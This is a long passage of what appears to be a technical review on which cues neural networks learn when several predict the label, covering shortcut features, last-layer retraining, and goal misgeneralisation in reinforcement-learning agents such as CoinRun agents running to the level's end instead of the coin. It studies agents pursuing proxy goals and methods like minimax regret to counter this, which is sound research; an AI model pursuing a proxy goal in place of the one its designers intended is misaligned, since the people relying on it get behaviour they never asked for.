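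The XOR experiment is compatible with the compression account. Relying on the 90% cue instead of the 80% cue saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits for 256 examples. The network should therefore rely on the easy cue if the XOR rule takes more than 65 extra bits to learn, which is plausible. With 100 times as many examples, the saving would be about 6,500 bits, and the account predicts that the network would switch to the XOR rule unless learning it took more extra bits than that. Hermann and Lampinen did not test this.

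The networks' reliance on the noisy linear cue is harder for this account to explain. Switching to a perfect slab cue saves 0.1 bits per label, or 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples. The account can explain why networks ignored the slabs only if learning one takes more bits than the switch saves in total. Shah and colleagues describe the slabs they used as quick to learn, which suggests that the number of bits is modest, though speed in training steps is not the same as the number of examples required. One could test whether the networks eventually come to rely on the more predictive cue by measuring the description length of the slabs for the same networks, then increasing the number of examples past the predicted switch.

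### When the simple cue makes no errors

In the last row of the table, both rules have $D(p)=0$, so the two code lengths differ by $L(c)-L(s)$ at every $N$. More data from the same source cannot correct the choice, because the simple rule makes no mistakes on the additional examples.

For fully predictive cues, the compression account and the views based on the course of training therefore both imply that a larger ambiguous set will not by itself lead the network to rely on the complex cue. An exception to the simple cue can change the outcome, and so can a change in which cue is easier for the network to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the complex cue easier, because a pretrained network has already learned part of the complex rule and needs fewer bits for the rest. If the complex cue then needs fewer bits than the simple one, the same formula predicts that the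 network will rely on it even without exceptions in the data.

### A cue of one pixel

A single pixel that reveals the label tests whether a simple cue must cover a large area for a network to rely on it. The rule linking the pixel to the label is about as simple as a rule for images can be, but the pixel covers the smallest possible area. If area determined availability, networks should ignore the pixel and rely on the rest of the picture.

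A cue can be highly available even if it covers little of an image. Hermann and colleagues cite Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, for the finding that networks may classify by individual diagnostic pixels instead of the wider content of an image. In Lim and colleagues' training images, a 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner matched the label 95% of the time, and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a small convolutional network focused on that patch instead of the handwritten digit.

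A fixed position may be the reason. The following estimate is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that an object of 400 pixels appears at a random place in a 224 by 224 image, and that its brightness differs by $a$ between two classes. It covers any given pixel in only 0.8% of images, so the average difference between the classes is small at each pixel. Taken over the whole image, that average difference is a vector of length

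$$\frac{400\,a}{224}\approx1.8\,a$$

A single pixel that differs by $a$ and always appears in the same place gives a vector of length $a$. For a linear classifier early in training, one fixed pixel therefore counts more than half as much as a moving object of 400 pixels. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, so they can detect a moving object more easily than this estimate implies. Many also average over positions near the output, which dilutes the effect of a single pixel. Area should therefore matter more for them, as it did for the ResNet-18 with the circle and square.

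Networks do not always rely on a tiny cue, however. In experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, they relied more on the handwritten digit when trained with SGD and more on the added pixel when trained with Muon, so neither the simplicity of the pixel's rule nor its small area decided the outcome by itself.

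## Whether the losing cue is unlearned or only unused

A network whose answers ignore a cue may never have learned to compute it, or may compute it and give it no weight. The difference determines how much work it takes to make the network use that cue. Most classifiers end in a linear layer,

$$f(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)+b$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations that the earlier layers produce. If $\phi(x)$ already separates circles from squares, a designer who wants the network to go by shape only has to find new values for $w$ and $b$, which takes little data and computing time. If it does not, no choice of $w$ will help. The earlier layers then need new training, on data that reward the use of shape.

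Being able to decode a cue from a trained network does not by itself show that the network learned it. Some cues can be decoded from a network with random weights, and others may become decodable as a by-product of learning the winning cue. A fair test compares the trained network with one trained on data in which the losing cue did not predict the label.

### Evidence that the losing cue fades

Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, shape was less decodable in two layers of AlexNet after training than before. When the two perfectly predictive cues were shape and texture, texture became less decodable in the last convolutional layer. Training had a similar effect on properties that were irrelevant to the label.

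Their experiment with 32-bit inputs suggests what such a loss can consist of. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the XOR cue only from networks that relied on it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones. Yet they could still decode a single input bit from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy. The networks had kept much of the raw material without computing the combination. Errors in the bits also compound: if two bits are each read correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, their XOR comes out right only 68% of the time. (The XOR cue was imperfect, so the result does not concern two perfect cues.)

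The slab experiments do not show whether the networks failed to learn the complex cues or learned them without using them, because Shah and colleagues measured only outputs. Shuffling the complex cues left the outputs essentially identical, but the same would happen in a network that had a perfect internal slab detector and gave it zero weight in the last layer.

### What survives when both cues are perfect

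Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined the internals of networks trained on images of the digit-and-photograph kind. The upper half of each image showed a 0 or a 1, and the lower half showed one of two harder digits, one of two garments, or a car or truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on images in which each half perfectly predicted the label. They then tested it on all combinations of halves, with the lower half determining the correct label. Accuracy on the worst combination was 0%.

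They then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its last convolutional layer, using images in which the halves varied independently. Blanking out the upper half would have been a less reliable test, because a blank has few white pixels and so resembles a 1 more than a 0. A network that still relied on the upper half could respond to that resemblance.

As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the procedure with networks that had learned only to tell the upper digits apart.

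| Lower half | Decoded after training on both cues | Decoded after training on the upper digit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | similar to the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | similar to the control | 61.4% |

Only the first row shows that the networks learned something about the losing cue from the ambiguous data. The garments were highly decodable, but about as decodable from a network that had no reason to learn about them. For cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, little was decodable in either case.

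This changed when the upper digit matched the label in 99% of the training images instead of all of them. For all three pairs, the lower half then became almost as decodable as its difficulty allowed. One conflicting image in a hundred was therefore enough for the networks to learn the harder cue, even if they did not rely on it to classify images.

Pretrained networks retained more of the losing cue. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images in which the landscape always matched the bird. The network classified 38.4% of birds correctly on the worst combination of bird and landscape. The figure was 94% when plain grey replaced the landscape, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. When the task was to name the landscape instead, accuracy was 36.1% on the worst combination and 92.7% on landscapes without birds. ImageNet contains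 many kinds of birds, so the network could probably tell them apart before fine-tuning.

A network may also use the losing cue, but too weakly to change its answers. In a Waterbirds network, the output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the landscape alone, so the bird could lower the network's confidence in its answer without changing that answer.

### Retraining only the last layer

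Kirichenko and colleagues turned their decoding test into a remedy called *deep feature reweighting*. They train a network as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and unwanted cue is equally common. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination.

| Task | Unwanted cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | landscape | 74.9% | 92.9% |
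| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell in all four tasks, from 98.1% to 94.2% for the birds, because the unwanted cue does help on typical examples.

These gains show that the networks held information they were underusing, but the conditions made this more likely. All the networks were pretrained, and the unwanted cues were imperfect. For instance, the landscape matched the bird in 95% of training images. The results are therefore weak evidence about a network trained from scratch on two perfect cues.

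Even with pretraining, a new last layer may recover only part of a cue. On photographs whose shape and texture indicated different objects, a standard ImageNet network chose the object indicated by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that last-layer retraining can help the worst-performing group but leaves networks susceptible to unwanted cues.

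### Blocking the directions that earlier networks used

Without conflicting examples, a designer can try to prevent a new network from learning the winning cue in the same way. The 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* does this with digits and photographs. It first trains a four-layer, fully connected network normally, then decomposes each weight matrix:

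$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly the layer responds to it. The method stores the three directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ as columns of a matrix $V$, gives the network fresh random weights, and trains again with the gradient

$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

This removes the part of each update that lies along a stored direction. The method also applies the same projection to the weights. Each round adds three directions to $V$.

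In the first round, replacing the digits with those of the other class raised the error to nearly 100%, while replacing the photographs changed almost nothing. Ordinary training therefore made the networks rely on the digit alone, as in the original experiments. In later rounds, the error from replacing digits fell below 50% and the error from replacing photographs rose to between 60% and somewhat over 70%, so the networks had come to rely more on the photograph. Error on ordinary new images also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify.

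Each later network started from new random weights, so this does not show that the first network had learned the photographs and left them unused. A more direct test is to see how well linear classifiers can tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks combined. Their accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late ones, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the second figure. The early figure is close to the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from networks trained on digits alone, though with a different architecture. For this pair of cues, the evidence favours the view that the losing cue is unlearned rather than only unused.

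Blocking directions did not help on a larger scale. The thesis reports an experiment in which a linear classifier used the combined activations of sets of networks trained on ImageNet to classify a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random initialisation. A new network can apparently learn the same cue again along directions at right angles to the blocked ones. Penalising similarity between the networks' activations raised accuracy to 35.7%, which suggests that separate ordinary training runs had missed some usable information.

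### Equally learned cues with unequal shares

Even when a network has learned two cues equally well, one may take up far more of its activations than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann removed the competition between cues by giving each its own output. They trained small networks to compute two features of a 32-bit input. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly.

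The researchers measured how much of the variation in the activations each cue explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|Wc(x)-\phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cue's value, $W$ gives the best linear prediction of the activations from that value, and the activations are mean-centered. According to *Representation biases*, the easy cue explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The easy cue's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that cue, and this growth was fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

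The small share did not mean that the hard cue was unused. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction for one cue, the network's answer about that cue flipped for every input, while its answer about the other stayed the same. The hard cue needed the smaller shift. A small model, offered here as an illustration, shows why. Let the two cues $e$ and $h$ be $+1$ or $-1$, independently, and let

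$$\phi=3e\,u+h\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at right angles. The easy cue explains 90% of the variation and the hard one 10%, yet a linear classifier can read either perfectly. Flipping $e$ takes a shift of 6 and flipping $h$ a shift of 2.

The model also shows why a new last layer needs examples in which the cues conflict. If $e$ and $h$ both match a new label perfectly, then by the linear two-cue calculation from the section on ease of extraction, the easy cue supplies nine times as much of the output as the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues found a related effect in new classifiers trained on their networks' activations. These classifiers relied on the two cues equally when both predicted the new label weakly, and increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive.

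Methods that summarise a network by its largest patterns of activity can miss cues that it uses. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the network's activity varied most, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy cue but fell to chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. A network that computed both cues looked very similar to one that computed only the easy cue, and very different from one that computed only the hard cue.

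Part of the gap may come from the measurement. A network can build an XOR from simpler parts in several ways, so much of its activity may reflect those parts and vary little with the final answer. When the researchers trained networks on the hard cue first and counted the variation tied to every pattern of that cue's input bits, the gap disappeared. The easier cue does not always account for more of the variation. In ResNets trained to report the colour, shape and texture of single objects in images, shape accounted for the most variation, although the networks learned colour faster.

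*Representation biases* counts a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can decode the expected information from it and changing it alters behaviour as expected. These criteria don't depend on how much of the network's activity the pattern accounts for.

### Training predictors to disagree

Another approach is to train several predictors that all fit the ambiguous labels but respond differently to unlabelled images in which the cues conflict. Lee and colleagues proposed one such method, DivDis, in 2022. One way to make the predictors differ is to penalise the information their answers share.

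For example, suppose that red circles have label 1, blue squares have label 2, and the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of colour and shape equally often. Four rules based on colour and shape fit the labels: go by colour, go by shape, answer 1 if the object is red or round, and answer 1 only if it is both. The table gives the mutual information between two predictors' answers on the unlabelled images.

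| First predictor | Second predictor | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 1 bit |
| colour | red or round | 0.31 bits |
| red or round | red and round | 0.12 bits |
| colour | shape | 0 bits |

The penalty favours the pair in which one predictor uses colour and the other uses shape, even if ordinary training would always produce a predictor that uses colour. Rewarding disagreement alone would be less selective, because the pair in the third row also disagrees on every red square and blue circle. Both versions need unlabelled images in which the cues conflict, because all four rules give the same answers on images like those in training.

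Training predictors to differ does not ensure that their differences are useful. The 2026 thesis tried a related method on language models, penalising each new model for agreeing with earlier ones on the training text. On text from another source, the combined models had a loss of 7.66 to 7.69, depending on the penalty, compared with 7.68 for models that differed only in their random initialisation. The thesis suggests that some of the differing predictions were right and others wrong, with no way to tell which.

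In the colour and shape example, the method cannot determine which predictor the designers want, because swapping the two leaves the training loss, the penalty and the pair of predictions unchanged. Someone has to supply that information, for instance by labelling a few conflict images. If one predictor is right on 90% of these images and the other on the remaining 10%, labels for five independently chosen conflict images identify the better predictor about 99% of the time. That is far fewer labels than training a network usually takes, but it works only if one of the predictors has learned the intended cue.

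## Which cue a reinforcement-learning agent pursues

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, which turn a cue into a label. A reinforcement-learning agent uses cues to choose a series of actions, and its reward depends on where those actions lead. When two goals earn the same reward in training, a conflict test puts them in different places and records where the agent goes.

Langosco and colleagues ran the first such tests of goal misgeneralisation in 2022, using modified games from Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. The agents received only the pixels on the screen. They trained for 200 million steps, normally on 100,000 levels, so they could not succeed by memorising routes.

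### Four games with a competing goal

| Game | Rewarded in training | Competing goal | Conflict test | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | reaching the coin | reaching the right-hand end | coin in a random place | ran to the end and ignored the coin |
| Cheese maze | reaching the cheese | reaching the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the corner |
| Line-and-gem maze | reaching a yellow diagonal line | following either its colour or its shape | yellow gem and red line | went to the gem |
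| Keys and chests | opening chests | collecting keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, agents could pursue either a position or a visible object, and they mostly pursued the position. The coin still had some influence in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would.

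The line-and-gem maze placed the yellow line at random during training, so the agent could not use position as a cue. In the test, the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Training did not determine whether the goal was yellow objects or lines, so this is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

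Keys and chests differs from the others because its proxy was imperfect. Only opening chests earns reward, and each chest uses up a key, so an agent that collected keys and opened nothing would earn nothing. But training levels had twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so it is useful to collect them all. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them, which delayed their reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

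Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often. Simpler features could explain why an agent learns to go right, which does not require recognising a coin, and frequency could explain why an agent learns to collect keys, since it picks up a key before it can open any chest. The researchers did not measure how easy each goal was to learn, so these explanations remain plausible guesses.

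### Different proxies in two parts of one agent

The agents had two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates the reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated. One might therefore expect the actor to adopt whatever proxy the critic has learned.

Langosco and colleagues checked this in CoinRun by collecting the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. When they mapped which pixels affected the estimate most, the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin.

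They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value being next to the wall, but neither had learned to look for the coin.

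Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the intended goal.

### Preferences between 24 objects

One conflict test reveals little about what else an agent would pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Brown and Young tested each agent on many pairs of objects. They trained the agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze had one goal object, a red, blue or black cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it incurred a penalty of 0.1. The object's colour and shape stayed the same throughout a stage of training, so both were fully predictive.

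The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects. They then trained copies of every agent on a second object, which was always red or black. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108. For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

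They first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to summarise with one score per object. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of two objects, the probability of choosing A over B should be

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

No set of scores could fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The average excludes near ties, in which the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

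This consistency was not inevitable, because the 108 agents had never seen two objects at once. But it doesn't show that they represented goals in any rich sense, because an agent that added up the outputs of a red detector and a cross detector would be just as consistent.

On average, agents trained on a single object generalised more by shape than by colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. But individual agents differed widely. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

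Agents also kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and hindered learning of the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the goals therefore mattered when they shared a feature, but the researchers found no strong effect of order otherwise.

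### A model of how earlier goals carry over

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list $w$ of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. Each object has a list $\phi$ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The object's value to the agent is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$$

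The matrix $S$ contains the *saliencies*. Its diagonal entries determine how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and its off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another. When the object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

To simulate training on a goal $\phi_g$, the model adjusts $w$ step by step to make reaching the goal more likely. The quantity it increases also includes a reward for randomness, with strength $\tau$, to reflect the fact that real agents do not pursue their goals perfectly. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. They all point in the direction $S^{T}\phi_g$, so the result of a completed stage is

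$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\|S^{T}\phi_g\|^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g$$

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's current value falls short of $1/\tau$. The formula is a projection, so it makes the smallest change to $w$ that removes the shortfall. If earlier training has already made the agent value the goal enough, $w$ does not change.

For example, suppose that every shape has saliency 2, every colour has saliency 1, and the other entries of $S$ are zero. An agent starts with $w=0$ and trains on a red cross. The vector $S^{T}\phi_g$ has a 2 for cross and a 1 for red, so its squared length is 5. In units of $1/\tau$, the entries of $w$ become 2/5 for cross and 1/5 for red. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives the value of each feature:

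$$\text{cross: }2\times\tfrac25=\tfrac45,\qquad \text{red: }1\times\tfrac15=\tfrac15$$

A blue cross, which shares only the goal's shape, therefore has 4/5 of the goal's value, and a red ring, which shares only its colour, has 1/5. Saliency enters the calculation twice, as size did in the linear two-cue case.

A fourfold difference in value can produce only a moderate preference. Brown and Young's fitted value of $\tau$ is 0.698, which makes the goal's value about 1.43. The blue cross is then worth 1.15 and the red ring 0.29. Under the model, the agent would choose the cross in about 70% of the episodes in which it reached either object.

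The same saliencies show how an earlier goal affects a later one. Suppose the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. The table gives each feature's value in units of $1/\tau$.

| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red diamond, then the red cross | After the red cross alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Diamond | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

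When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.20 because it is red. The shortfall is only 0.80, so the agent learns less about crosses than it would if it started from scratch. Brown and Young compare this to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward. The effect also resembles gradient starvation.

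The diamond keeps its full value because the second stage contains no diamonds. In this example, the red diamond ends up with a value of 1.16 and the red cross with 1, so the model predicts that the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents: 55 saliencies, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. They measured prediction error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting that all outcomes were equally likely. No method that adds up feature values could have scored below 0.125 on these data. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the preferences of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for chance.

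The model compares less favourably with simpler versions of itself. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, which supports the claim that early goals persist. But a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. The data therefore support persistence much more strongly than the step-by-step projection.

All the agents shared one network design and one training algorithm, and were tested in one kind of maze. Brown and Young argue that having many related training sequences partly makes up for running each with only one seed. That argument is reasonable for averages over many agents but weaker for a single case such as the red diamond.

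### Colour in one maze and shape in another

The agent in the line-and-gem maze followed colour, whereas shape had more influence than colour in the 2026 mazes. One likely reason is the size of the objects in pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a square in the largest of the original mazes was only two or three pixels wide after the game shrank the image for the agent. A visible line or gem consisted of one to four coloured pixels. At that size, a diagonal line and a gem barely differ in shape, but yellow and red still differ clearly. Squares in the 2026 mazes were larger, at 16 by 16 pixels.

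The preference for colour may also be weaker than 89% suggests. The line had disappeared from about half of the shrunken images. If the agent always reached the gem first when the line was invisible, it needed to do so in only about 78% of the other episodes to average 89% overall.

Low resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents also chose the gem in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, where the shapes were visible. The researchers attribute much of this to the colour channels described earlier.

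Colour channels may not explain the difference between the two studies. The walls of the 2026 mazes were black, so the floor was presumably lighter. On a white floor, a red object stands out in the green and blue channels, and a blue object stands out in the red and green ones. An agent that had learned to find a red cross through the blue channel would therefore miss a blue cross, just as some agents in the simplified mazes could not detect a red line. If the 2026 floor was white, changing an object's colour could hide it from some agents in both designs, yet agents favoured shape in only one of them.

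Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found flaws in the original drawings. The red line had a few yellow pixels on it, and the yellow line and yellow gem were slightly different shades. These flaws should have made colour a less reliable cue to the gem, so they do not explain why the agent followed colour.

The choice of shape probably matters too. In Brown and Young's model, the diagonal entries of $SS^{T}$ measure how strongly each feature drives generalisation. The features that appeared in training goals had the following fitted values.

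| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is weaker than red or blue, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond. Testing only this object would have suggested that colour beats shape, while testing only the red cross would have suggested the opposite. The line-and-gem maze used only one training object, a thin line, which may also have been a weak shape. These results do not support a general ranking of colour and shape. To separate the effects of size, colour channel and shape, one could draw the same objects at several resolutions and on several floors, and train many agents on each version.

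### Levels that separate the goals

As with classifiers, a small share of conflicting examples can change what an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's 100,000 training levels (about 2,000 levels), agents missed it much less often in the test. Larger shares reduced the failures further.

In the cheese maze, they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Many of these training levels had cheese outside the corner square, so the two goals often conflicted. Agents probably kept relying on location because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so the conflict did little harm to their performance.

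The latent policy gradient model shows how a second object can separate two cues. Suppose that the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains an unrewarded red ring. With the simple saliencies used above, the training push on each feature is proportional to the following quantities, where $\Pi_g$, $\Pi_d$ and $\Pi_0$ are the probabilities that the agent reaches the cross, the ring or neither:

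$$\text{cross: }1-\Pi_g,\qquad \text{ring: }-\Pi_d,\qquad \text{red: }(1-\Pi_g)-\Pi_d=\Pi_0$$

Red helps the agent find an object but not choose the right one. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of the two objects, training barely changes the value of red. The cross continues to gain value and the ring to lose it until the probability of reaching the cross is about 81%. At that point, with the fitted $\tau$, the model's reward for randomness stops all adjustments.

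### Searching for levels with high regret

Designers may not know which proxy an agent is following, and so may not know which levels to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose searching for levels on which the agent does much worse than it could. They measure this by the *regret* of the agent's policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$:

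$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward under the intended goal, with later rewards discounted. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. Searching for high-regret levels therefore finds levels that separate the two goals, without anyone having to specify the proxy.

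Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. In *minimax regret* training, a procedure called the adversary instead selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about each approach. They scale rewards so that a policy's return on any level lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that training finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and that fewer than 1% of training levels separate the goals. A policy that always follows the proxy falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return, even if it fails on all of those levels, so ordinary training may end with that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it does not model which policies training favours.

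Under minimax regret, a policy within 0.01 of the best possible has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level the adversary can choose, because the agent can see which level it is in and one policy can in principle be optimal on all of them. The policy therefore stays within 0.01 of optimal when the mixture of levels changes, however rare the separating levels were in training. The guarantee is weaker when agents can see only part of a level.

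The researchers tested this with three games on small grids. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in separating levels. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents without any separating levels and others only on separating levels.

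Under ordinary training, agents typically pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up at least about 10% of training levels in the corner game and in keys and chests, or about 1% in the dish game. Substantially longer training in the dish game made agents only slightly more robust, even though training kept generating new levels and so supplied more separating ones. The share of separating levels therefore seems to matter, as well as their number.

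Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes similar levels by randomly editing small parts of the stored ones. In the corner game, both methods worked when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some versions worked with fewer. When the researchers calculated the highest possible reward for each level exactly, the editing method worked in all three games at every share of such levels above zero, including one in 100,000.

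Designers usually can't make that calculation. A more practical estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level minus its current average. In keys and chests this estimate failed because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so both the highest recorded reward and the estimated regret stayed low. The adversary then chose the wrong levels, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

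Neither method worked when the original mixture had no separating levels and the edits could not create any. If following the proxy earns the full reward on every level that training can reach, a proxy-following policy has zero regret on all of them. The policy therefore already satisfies the minimax objective, and the adversary cannot find a level that exposes it. When the researchers allowed edits that could create separating levels, the editing method prevented goal misgeneralisation, even though the original mixture had none.

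The reward must also be correct on the levels that the search finds. It is correct in the cheese games because the program tracks where the cheese is and rewards the agent for reaching it. In the line-and-gem maze, an adversary could place a red line and a yellow gem in the same level, but it could not calculate regret until the designers decided which one should earn the reward.

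## What the results predict about proxy and intended goals

Most of the evidence about which cues networks rely on comes from classifiers, but designers of an agent want to know which goal it will pursue. Applying this evidence to goals requires five premises.

1. A proxy goal earns as much reward in training as the intended goal, or nearly as much.
2. Training favours some cues over others in a way that people can identify beforehand.
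3. The cue that training favours also determines which outcome an agent seeks.
4. The favoured cue belongs to the proxy, not to the intended goal.
5. The agent stays competent in situations where the two goals require different actions.

If all five are true, the agent will skilfully pursue the proxy in those situations.

Designers can check whether a proxy earns full reward in training, but only if they think of that proxy. The best evidence that networks predictably prefer some cues over others comes from experiments where researchers ranked the cues before training, as they did with the slab data. Researchers have not agreed on a ranking for cues in natural images.

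The step from cues to goals has the least direct support. Brown and Young used the choices of already trained agents to estimate how strongly each colour and shape attracts an agent. A direct test would measure how easily each cue can be decoded from an agent's untrained network, then check whether this predicts the goal the agent learns. Neither Brown and Young nor Langosco and colleagues ran such a test.

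Whether the favoured cue belongs to the proxy depends on the task, so the premise can't be settled in general. In some cases the agent also loses its competence. The sphere-visiting agent got stuck when its view was upside down, and a stuck agent isn't pursuing any goal.

### The coin at the right-hand end

The five views predict the following about an agent trained on the original CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end.

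| View | Prediction | What one must know first |
|---|---|---|
| The simplest sufficient cue wins | The agent goes right, if that is the simpler rule | A measure of simplicity that ranks the two rules before training |
| The cue with the most solutions wins | The agent goes right, if more parameter settings do so | Each rule's share of the settings, and whether training follows those shares |
| The easiest cue to extract wins | The agent goes right, unless the coin is very easy to detect | How easily the untrained network registers the coin and the agent's position, and how the optimiser treats each |
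| Earlier training decides | A new agent may go right, while one that has collected coins elsewhere may go to the coin | What the agent learned before |
| Chance decides | Some agents go right and others go to the coin | The share of each over many seeds |

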